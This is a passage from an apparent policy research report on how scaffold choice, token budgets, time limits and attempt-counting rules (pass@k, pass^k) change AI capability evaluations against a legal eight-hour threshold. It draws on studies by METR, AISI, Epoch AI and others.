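If straight-line extrapolations usually overshoot, a regulator could cautiously use them to grant exemptions, because a model is probably below the threshold if its line stays well below it at the actor's budget. This could fail for a task that the agent never solves cheaply but would solve with enough money, because the cheap runs would show a flat line at zero. A few expensive runs on the hardest tasks would catch some of these cases for far less than the cost of a full curve.

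Forecasts of this kind work best for the small firm, whose budget a tester can match. For the state, they can extrapolate to higher spending but cannot predict what fifty specialists would invent in a year. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A regulator that adopts the clause covering states may have to presume that a frontier model exceeds the threshold unless its developer can show that it falls well below it.

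## How much the scaffold changes the result

A regulator loses little by testing models in a standard scaffold if they score about the same in any decent one. But if changing the scaffold can move scores by thirty points, the test may exempt models that a competent programmer could get over the threshold in an afternoon. Researchers have run the same models in different scaffolds many times and found anything from no measurable difference to nearly double the score.

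### A gap of 28 points on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one of the larger gaps. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was the usual ReAct loop. In the second, "planner-actor-rater", the model plans the next steps, carries them out and reviews its answer, which it can send back for more work. In the third, "planner-then-executor", the model writes a whole plan without any tools, then follows it from a fresh start.

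These are the scores on Level 2, the harder of the two levels Starace used:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7 gained 28 points from a change of scaffold, while GPT-5.5 gained 6. The planner-then-executor scaffold was the best of the three for Gemini and the worst for Haiku. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of the Claude models on the easier level, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder level, however, Opus had the largest gap of all five models.

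One flaw in the study is that the ReAct agents had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools. If you compare only those two, Opus's gap between scaffolds on Level 2 falls from 28 points to 1, though Haiku's is still 26 and Gemini's is 11. The headline figure may therefore be due more to the web browser than to how the scaffold arranges the agent's loop.

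Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 ended in an error. Most of these errors came from a fault in how Anthropic's software handled failed web requests, which affected only Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The table leaves out the runs with that fault. If they count as failures, Opus's gap is 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, because the fault tended to occur after compaction had removed earlier web addresses. That happens in long runs, which may well be on harder questions.

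Finally, Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, to control costs. Few people would use Opus 4.7 that way on a hard task. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning. If so, the gaps would be smaller with reasoning switched on.

### CORE-Bench after the corrections

In the best-known example of a scaffold effect, Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when the model was moved from CORE-Agent, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's own scaffold, to Claude Code. But at the time, the leaderboard's team corrected grading errors only in the Claude Code result, so nobody knew what the original 42% with CORE-Agent would have been under fair grading.

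Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, have since repaired the benchmark and rerun both scaffolds. They fixed or removed faulty tasks, closed shortcuts and added ten new tasks, for a total of 39. On the new version, Opus 4.5 scores 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks, so the score no longer doubles between scaffolds. The comparison still favours Claude Code, because the model had reasoning switched on there. Since the tasks changed along with the grading, we can't say how much of the original gap was a grading error.

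A different model now has the large gap:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode (open-source) | Developer's own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 82% | 90% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 92% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 85% | 95% (Codex CLI) |

GPT-5.4's scores with CORE-Agent and with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, differ by 44 points. This is the most convincing large effect in any of these studies, because the tasks and reasoning setting were the same and the grading had already been through a round of corrections.

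Judging from the transcripts, the difference may come from how agents respond when a paper's code fails to run. An agent can find the fault and fix it, or write its own version. Nadgir and colleagues found that fixes succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. Agents in Codex CLI chose to fix the code in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent.

Bugs also caused some of the gap. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted the wrong number, while Opus 4.6 noticed the broken links, replaced them and solved the task. METR's elicitation guidelines call for a tester to repair a bug like this before counting the failure. A regulator that published CORE-Agent as its reference scaffold without reading the transcripts would have exempted GPT-5.4 from any threshold between 51% and 95%.

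Identical scores can hide differences too. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed between the two scaffolds on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one of the three scaffolds. This gives some support for trying several scaffolds, but each had only one run per task, so part of the improvement comes from making three attempts, which would help in any single scaffold too.

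### Where the scaffold made little difference

People often ask METR whether its time horizons are too low because it uses its own general scaffolds instead of commercial coding agents. To check, METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and in February 2026 it published a comparison with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate them.

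METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and recalculates both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it was slightly worse. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. METR's earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement.

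This is good evidence that commercial agents don't greatly change the result on METR's tasks, but it is weaker evidence for using a single standard scaffold. A bootstrap share near 50% means that METR couldn't tell which scaffold was better, and a moderate difference could still exist. METR also used a different one of its own scaffolds for each model. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR probably compared each commercial product with the better of its two scaffolds for that model.

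Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two Chinese models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48%, 50% and 50%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38%, 46% and 46%. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest of the three. A tight token cap could therefore make OpenCode look much worse than Goose, even though they solved about the same number of tasks.

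Part of that fortyfold gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's figures come to roughly 13,000 tokens per task over about 18 turns, or a little over 700 a turn, which looks too low if Goose counts the whole history every time the model reads it. The turn limits also differed, since two scaffolds stopped at 40 turns and OpenCode had only a 15-minute time limit.

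*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to find that the scaffold has a small effect. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific fields, on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown compounds. Of the variance explained by the study's statistical model, the AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

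Those percentages depend heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so large differences between models were almost guaranteed. The two scaffolds were ReAct and a similar loop with structured tool calls. If the researchers had used three equally strong models, the models' share of the variance would have fallen and the scaffold's share would have risen, even with no change in the scaffold's effect. The study shows that a better scaffold rarely makes up for a much weaker model, but it provides much less evidence about a model that scores five points below a legal threshold.

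### Do better models need the scaffold less?

The scaffold seems to matter less for newer models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% across six scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scores 76.8% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands, so the gap has apparently shrunk from 20 points to less than one.

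The width of the older range depends on one result, however.

The lowest score, 33.6%, appears to date from June 2024 and may come from an earlier version of the model. Without it, the older model's scores span less than five points. Guo and colleagues also had only two open scaffolds to compare for Opus 4.5, and scores near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ.

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, do not converge in this way. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Opus 4.6 ranges from 58.0% to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. These are public leaderboard entries, not a controlled experiment, and some teams probably worked much harder on their scaffolds than others.

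Both models scored lowest with their developer's own product, Opus with Claude Code and Gemini with Gemini CLI. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will perform best with its developer's own agent.

Adding components to a scaffold doesn't always improve it either. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school maths problems, it scored 43% with tools, structured reasoning and self-reflection, but only 24% with all five.

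The interference faded in stronger models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations Liu tried on the document questions scored within a quarter of a point of each other. But these tasks had at most four steps, so memory and planning could not help much. On an eight-hour job, an agent without some form of memory may not finish.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the gaps are partly luck. Researchers usually report the difference between a model's best and worst scaffold, which tends to be above zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. If three identical scaffolds each had a 50% chance of solving any task and were run once on 50 tasks, the best and worst would differ by about 12 percentage points on average. With four scaffolds and 15 tasks, the average difference would be about 27 points.

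That is the largest gap in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which covers three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer service tasks. ReAct did come last for all three models. But if the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would still come last every time by chance in about one case in sixteen, so this is only weak evidence that ReAct is worse.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to see whether different scaffolds rank models in the same order. Their measure is close to 1 if the rankings match and close to 0 if one scaffold's ranking doesn't help predict another's. The measure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench and 0.15 on a benchmark of web browsing tasks. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only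 two or three scaffolds, and the web browsing figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

Adding tasks does little to fix an unreliable ranking. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models' underlying abilities, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds. With $n$ scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking is

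$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n}.$$

If the two variances are equal, testing with one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 no matter how many tasks the tester adds, and testing with four scaffolds gives 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate from the leaderboard's data that even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

CORE-Bench can have the most consistent model rankings and also some of the largest scaffold effects, because a poor scaffold can lower every model's score without changing their order.

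Scaffolds also differ in how well they suit the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair, and 34% in the leaderboard's generalist scaffold. This gap is much less surprising than one between two good coding agents, which are roughly what METR compared.

A scaffold's effect also depends on the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, in the original CORE-Bench results, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 18 points but lowered the older Opus 4.1's by almost 10. The leaderboard's team suggests that tuning by the developer may be one reason, and that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

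Commercial agents have a further handicap in an autonomy test because their developers built them to work with a user. METR noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report offering to do more "if you want", although there was no user to reply. An agent that stops there leaves the rest of its budget unused. METR thinks that extra prompting against giving up early might improve these scaffolds moderately, and a regulator could add such a prompt with little effort.

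### What a gap in points does to the eight-hour clause

Most of these studies report percentages, but the clause is about hours. The time-horizon curve from earlier allows a rough conversion. Suppose a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount $\Delta$ on tasks of every length. The 50% horizon is then multiplied by

$$e^{\Delta / b},$$

where $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

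With $b = 1$, MiniMax's rise from 38% to 46% would multiply its horizon by about 1.4. Opus 4.7's rise from 56% to 84% on GAIA would multiply it by about 4, enough to take a model from two hours to eight. GAIA questions are very different from eight-hour programming jobs, so these figures only show the scale of the problem. Still, on these figures, even an eight-point gap, which Vats and Golev could barely distinguish from chance, would move a model with a six-hour horizon past the threshold.

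### What this means for the three views

A single scaffold sometimes misses a great deal of what a model can do, and nobody can reliably predict which models this will affect. This supports using the best available elicitation, and GPT-5.4 is the strongest example. The evidence doesn't show that gaps of 30 or 40 points are normal between good scaffolds, or that more elaborate scaffolds are better. Much of the benefit in these studies came from trying a few existing scaffolds and fixing obvious bugs, which takes far less work than a month of engineering.

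A reference configuration is easiest to justify for software tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks, where a simple, well-maintained loop seems to perform nearly as well as the commercial products. Most of the tasks used for an eight-hour threshold would be of this kind. A reference configuration is hard to justify for web browsing. Even for software, the evidence favours the short list of scaffolds discussed earlier over a single one, since METR found that the two models it tested probably did best in different scaffolds.

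Many of these scaffolds are free, which is the main lesson for anyone who would define capability by the user. A hobbyist can download Goose, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent as easily as a state can, so differences between these scaffolds are a poor reason to score the two users differently. The customer's clause is different because it tests the product as sold. On the Terminal-Bench figures, an ordinary Claude Code user would have got 58% from Opus 4.6, while someone with a better scaffold got 76%.

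### An experiment that would settle most of it

Nobody has yet compared scaffolds in the way a regulator needs, using long tasks, current models and equal conditions. Such a comparison might use six models and 100 software tasks that would each take a skilled person one to sixteen hours. Each model would attempt every task five times in each of five scaffolds: a minimal loop, ReAct with compaction, a leading open-source agent, the developer's own product with a note that no user is present, and a scaffold that a good team had spent a month tuning for that model on separate tasks.

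Every run would use the same tools and reasoning settings, with a budget large enough that no scaffold would lose just because it ran out. People would check the grading without knowing which scaffold produced each answer. The experiment would take 15,000 runs. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, it would cost at most $3.75 million, about what METR expected a single evaluation under its protocol to cost.

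The useful result would be the ratio of each model's horizon in the tuned scaffold to its horizon in the best standard scaffold. If the ratio were about 1.2 for all six models, a regulator could use the standard scaffolds and set the safety margin $m$ at 1.2. If it were about 2 for all six, the regulator could do the same with a larger margin. But if it ranged from 1.1 for one model to 4 for another, no single margin would be fair to both, and the regulator would have to pay for proper elicitation of any model near the threshold.

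## How tokens, money and clock time change the result

A fair comparison of scaffolds or models needs a token budget large enough that none of them runs out. Until late 2025, testers could mostly ignore this. Many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake early in a run, so a larger budget raised the cost of a test without raising the score. In 2026, AISI published three pieces of work showing that larger budgets now raise the scores of the best models on some kinds of task.

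### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported on tests of models released before and during November 2025, each using its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction so that the models could continue working. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do them.

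AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If that run used its full 50 million tokens, it cost less than $1.20 per million, well below the hypothetical $5 in earlier examples. (Providers usually charge less for text the model has already read.) Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 a run. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000, which a regulator could easily afford.

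AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success on their harder tasks. It falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rises, because more of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests using the low point to choose a budget. That seems right for a company deciding whether to automate a job, but a legal test capped there could miss much of what a model can do, since its success rate may keep rising long after the cost per success starts to rise.

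All these results come from cyber tasks. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

### The budget at which a model crosses a threshold

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the law set the threshold at 20%, the same model would fall below it with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one.

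Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 25, which is about 4.6 doublings. The success rate rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds about 5.4. The model needs 15 more points to reach the threshold, or about 2.8 doublings:

$$B = 2 \text{ million} \times 2^{2.8} \approx 14 \text{ million tokens}.$$

A tester who set a cap of 10 million tokens would measure about 17% and exempt the model, but doubling the cap to 20 million would raise the result to about 23%, which is over the threshold.

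Under the same assumption, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that charts of these results make progress look steady because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, even though each equal gain takes a multiple of the tokens needed for the one before.

Gains per doubling are only approximately equal. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, explain the pattern by looking at individual tasks. A model that can solve a task tends to need a similar number of tokens each time, so its chance of success rises steeply around that number. The number differs between tasks, so the average over many tasks looks like a smooth line. The line tends to bend downwards at large budgets, as in *When Agents Slow Down*. If AISI's illustrative curve bends this way between its two ends, the model would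 reach 20% before 14 million tokens, but would need more than 180 million to reach 40%.

### Seven benchmarks

In AISI's June 2026 paper, McFadyen and colleagues examined whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used five of those benchmarks and ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same ReAct-style scaffold. The researchers looked up the limits other testers usually set, then measured how much scores improved when they raised those limits.

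The researchers raised some limits much further than others, so the last column of the table below divides each average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 point |
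| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | About 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | About 6 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | About 0.1 points |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the new limit, which was less than 50% higher than the highest usual one, so the small average gain does not mean that performance had levelled off. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

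The other two benchmarks were AISI's cyber tasks. On a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens didn't help, as every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000. The models had no tools and little to check a medical answer against. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can test its own work, for instance by running code it has written.

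Performance on SWE-Bench Pro levels off only at high token budgets. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance across SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench by about 25%. A regulator could therefore safely stop at 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro with these models, but a cap of 1 million would exempt models that should be covered.

In the scaffold comparison described earlier, METR also saw little change in Opus 4.5's time horizon on software tasks when it raised the model's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens. Perhaps 8 million tokens were already enough for nearly all the tasks the model had the skill to finish. This was one preliminary measurement of a model from November 2025, though, and later models might benefit from a higher limit.

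Researchers often can't tell whether a published score would have risen with a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including developers' own reports, and found that 69% gave no token limit and 77% gave no time limit. A regulator therefore can't simply adopt published scores.

### A cap cuts off the longest tasks first

In July 2026, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time people need for it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. Token use rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person eight hours would need roughly four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, although individual tasks varied a lot.

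Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens, and the requirement grows in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent capped at 2.5 million tokens can't finish any task that takes a person longer than two and a half hours, so its measured time horizon will be about that long at most, even if it has the skill for much longer tasks. The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none of the models AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

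Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more tokens on longer tasks should not be called inference scaling. A longer job also takes a person more hours, so an agent that uses more tokens on it may still cost the same fraction of what a person would be paid to do it. That differs from spending ten times as much on the same job for a slightly better chance of success.

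This suggests that a legal cap should grow with the length of the task. A flat cap of 50 million tokens is far more than a ten-minute task needs and may be too little for a 40-hour one. METR's protocol avoids this problem by setting the minimum budget at twice the cost of human labour for the task.

### The eight-hour clause at two different caps

AISI reported its July results as time horizons, so they apply to the eight-hour clause more directly than benchmark scores do. For the strongest models, the 80% time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. If the clause required 80% success, it would cover these models at the higher cap but not at the lower one.

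The horizon reaches eight hours somewhere in between. It gets there at about 21 million tokens if each doubling of tokens lengthens it by the same percentage, or at about 11 million if each doubling adds the same number of hours. AISI's result doesn't show which estimate is closer, so a cap anywhere in that range would leave the outcome uncertain.

The cap doesn't change the legal outcome for every model. Another recent model in AISI's results went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a sixfold increase, but is exempt at both caps.

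Low token caps also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower cap. At that rate, models with a measured horizon of two hours would need about nine months to reach eight hours. A regulator using the lower cap would start applying the law to frontier models at least nine months later than one using the higher cap.

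The evidence is less clear on whether newer models generally get more out of each extra token. MIRI finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time but sees no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues report that on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models improved faster as their budgets grew, but they found little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks they compared. AISI's 60% figure should therefore not be applied to other kinds of task.

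### A run that lasted 19 days

MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, shows how far the usual budgets can fall short of what a long task needs. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original and read the documentation, and hidden tests check whether the new version produces exactly the same output.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, which Epoch AI counts as near-perfect but not as a strict success. Many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped this run at 4% of its total cost.

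One run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. It probably failed, because The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So a very large budget gives a model the chance to finish a long job but doesn't make up for skills it lacks.

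The programs are open-source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and had failed to rebuild some they appeared to have memorised. These results don't rule out that memorisation helped.

The original MirrorCode paper allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs and set no time limit. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days for the public leaderboard. An attempt like the 19-day run would therefore end on day seven, even with tokens left.

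### Tokens, dollars, steps or hours

A token cap comes closest to fixing how much work the model itself may do, but providers don't all count tokens in the same way. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing algorithms, uses each provider's definitions to count reasoning tokens and stored text that a model rereads. A regulator can use its own scaffold to count the text that goes in and out, but it may have to rely on the provider to count hidden reasoning.

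Token caps also don't limit the other resources an agent uses. For this reason, *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling*, a study of agents that search for information, combines tokens and tool calls in a single measure of cost. Cunningham's note for METR (2026) recommends counting all costs, including the cost of any experiments the agent runs. An agent that trains neural networks might use $20 of tokens and $5,000 of rented chips, and a token cap would limit only the $20.

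Dollars cover all of this, and they are the natural unit if the law defines capability by what a user can spend. But the price per token is a poor guide to what a result costs. In *OpenRUA* (2026), in which AI agents control robots, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token of the models compared but cost about $93 per success, against $19 and $11 for the others. Newer models don't consistently cost more or less to run than older ones either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

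Prices may also depend on how popular a model is. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, but one read can serve a whole batch of users' requests. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) explains that the cost per token is therefore roughly proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the number of requests in the batch. If a provider passes this cost on, a model with few users will get fewer tokens under a dollar cap than an equally capable model with many.

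A limit on steps or turns is easy to enforce but hard to interpret, because a step can be a one-word command or a thousand lines of code. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that SWE-Bench Pro's usual limits of 50 to 250 turns correspond to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. Across that range, turns increase fivefold while tokens increase about 34-fold. Most of that difference is expected when the scaffold resends the whole history on every turn. If a law set a limit of 100 steps, the scaffold's design would largely determine how many tokens the system could use.

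Clock time is the least reliable unit for comparing models. A model's speed depends partly on how fast the chip's memory is, because the chip has to read the weights for each token. If one provider serves a model at 50 tokens a second and another serves the same model at 150, eight hours of continuous writing produces 1.4 million tokens on the slower service and 4.3 million on the faster one. The developer could also slow its own service during a test to lower the score. METR doesn't publish how long agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the set-up.

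On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a leaderboard of professional tasks, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, but Kimi ran for 61 hours and Opus for 177. A longer run also doesn't always produce more tokens. GPT-6 Astra wrote 5.1 million tokens in 80 hours, while Kimi wrote 8.5 million in its 61. These differences may come partly from the scaffolds and from time spent waiting for tools.

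Clock limits make sense when the user has a deadline. An attacker may have to finish before the defenders notice, and a law that defines capability by the user could include that deadline. In a reference configuration, however, it is better to end runs at the token cap and use a generous time limit only to catch runs that have stalled. To deal with slow services, McFadyen and colleagues sensibly reran any attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

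Tester A read "eight hours" as a deadline for the model. That deadline would probably make little difference on tasks that take a person eight hours, since agents usually finish them faster than people do. But it would have cut off the gotree run, a job that takes a person weeks, six hours before the end.

Cunningham recommends telling the agent its limit, whether it is set in tokens, money or time, because the limit can affect how the agent plans. In its Claude Code runs, METR used added messages to tell the model how many tokens it had left.

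### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working to define a "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a failure is good evidence about the model rather than just a sign that it ran out of tokens. AISI hasn't yet published a number or an exact rule for telling when more tokens have stopped helping.

McFadyen and colleagues provide most of what a rule would need. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, which excludes a single lucky success. They also measure how fast the score is still rising at the cap. If $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at budget $B$, the remaining growth is

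$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

and they describe it as weak when $g$ is less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. In AISI's illustration of 5% rising to 30%, $g$ is about 18 at 50 million tokens, so that cap would be much too low.

To set a cap this way, a regulator could keep doubling it until $g$ falls below 1 for the strongest current models. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, this demanding standard allows at most one of the 500 attempts to succeed in the second half of its budget, so one or two lucky runs could force another doubling. A regulator might reasonably accept a $g$ of 2 or 3.

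A flat curve can also be misleading. A turn limit, a timeout or poor compaction can stop a model from using its remaining tokens, and the result looks just like a lack of ability. If a tester on The Last Ones had counted only complete attacks, the score would have been zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and the tester might have stopped just before the first success became possible. AISI scored each of the attack's 32 steps, which makes progress visible much earlier.

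The main obstacle is likely to be cost. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, published in August 2026, says that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's trials, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. Those trials used public benchmarks of maths, science and writing, so the savings on long agent tasks could be smaller. The tool also prompts for more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find.

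Short runs can replace some of the long ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation involved five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens each. But they also found that new models solve new tasks in ways that are hard to predict. A regulator could use short runs to decide which models need a full test, but shouldn't use them to exempt a model near the threshold.

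If the regulator can't afford to run the test until the score stops rising, it can treat the last score as a lower bound. It could refuse to exempt a model whose score is just below the threshold and still rising, unless the developer pays for a longer run.

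## How many attempts to allow and how reliable success must be

A regulator that has set a token budget must also decide how many attempts a model gets at each task and how many of them must succeed. Tester A allowed one attempt and Tester B accepted at least one success in ten, but a stricter tester could require all ten to succeed. These rules can put different models over the threshold, even if every tester uses the same transcripts.

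### Two ways to count ten attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the chance that all of them succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A model that succeeds nine times in ten is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time.

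*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) measured success within a fixed number of attempts. Its system turned pseudocode into working programs 25.6% of the time with its best single translation, and 44.7% of the time when it could compile 100 candidates. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted the measure and showed how to estimate it properly. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

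*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, because a shop needs its customer service agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

A tester never knows $p$ exactly and has to estimate both measures from $n$ runs with $c$ successes. The unbiased estimates for one task are

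$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

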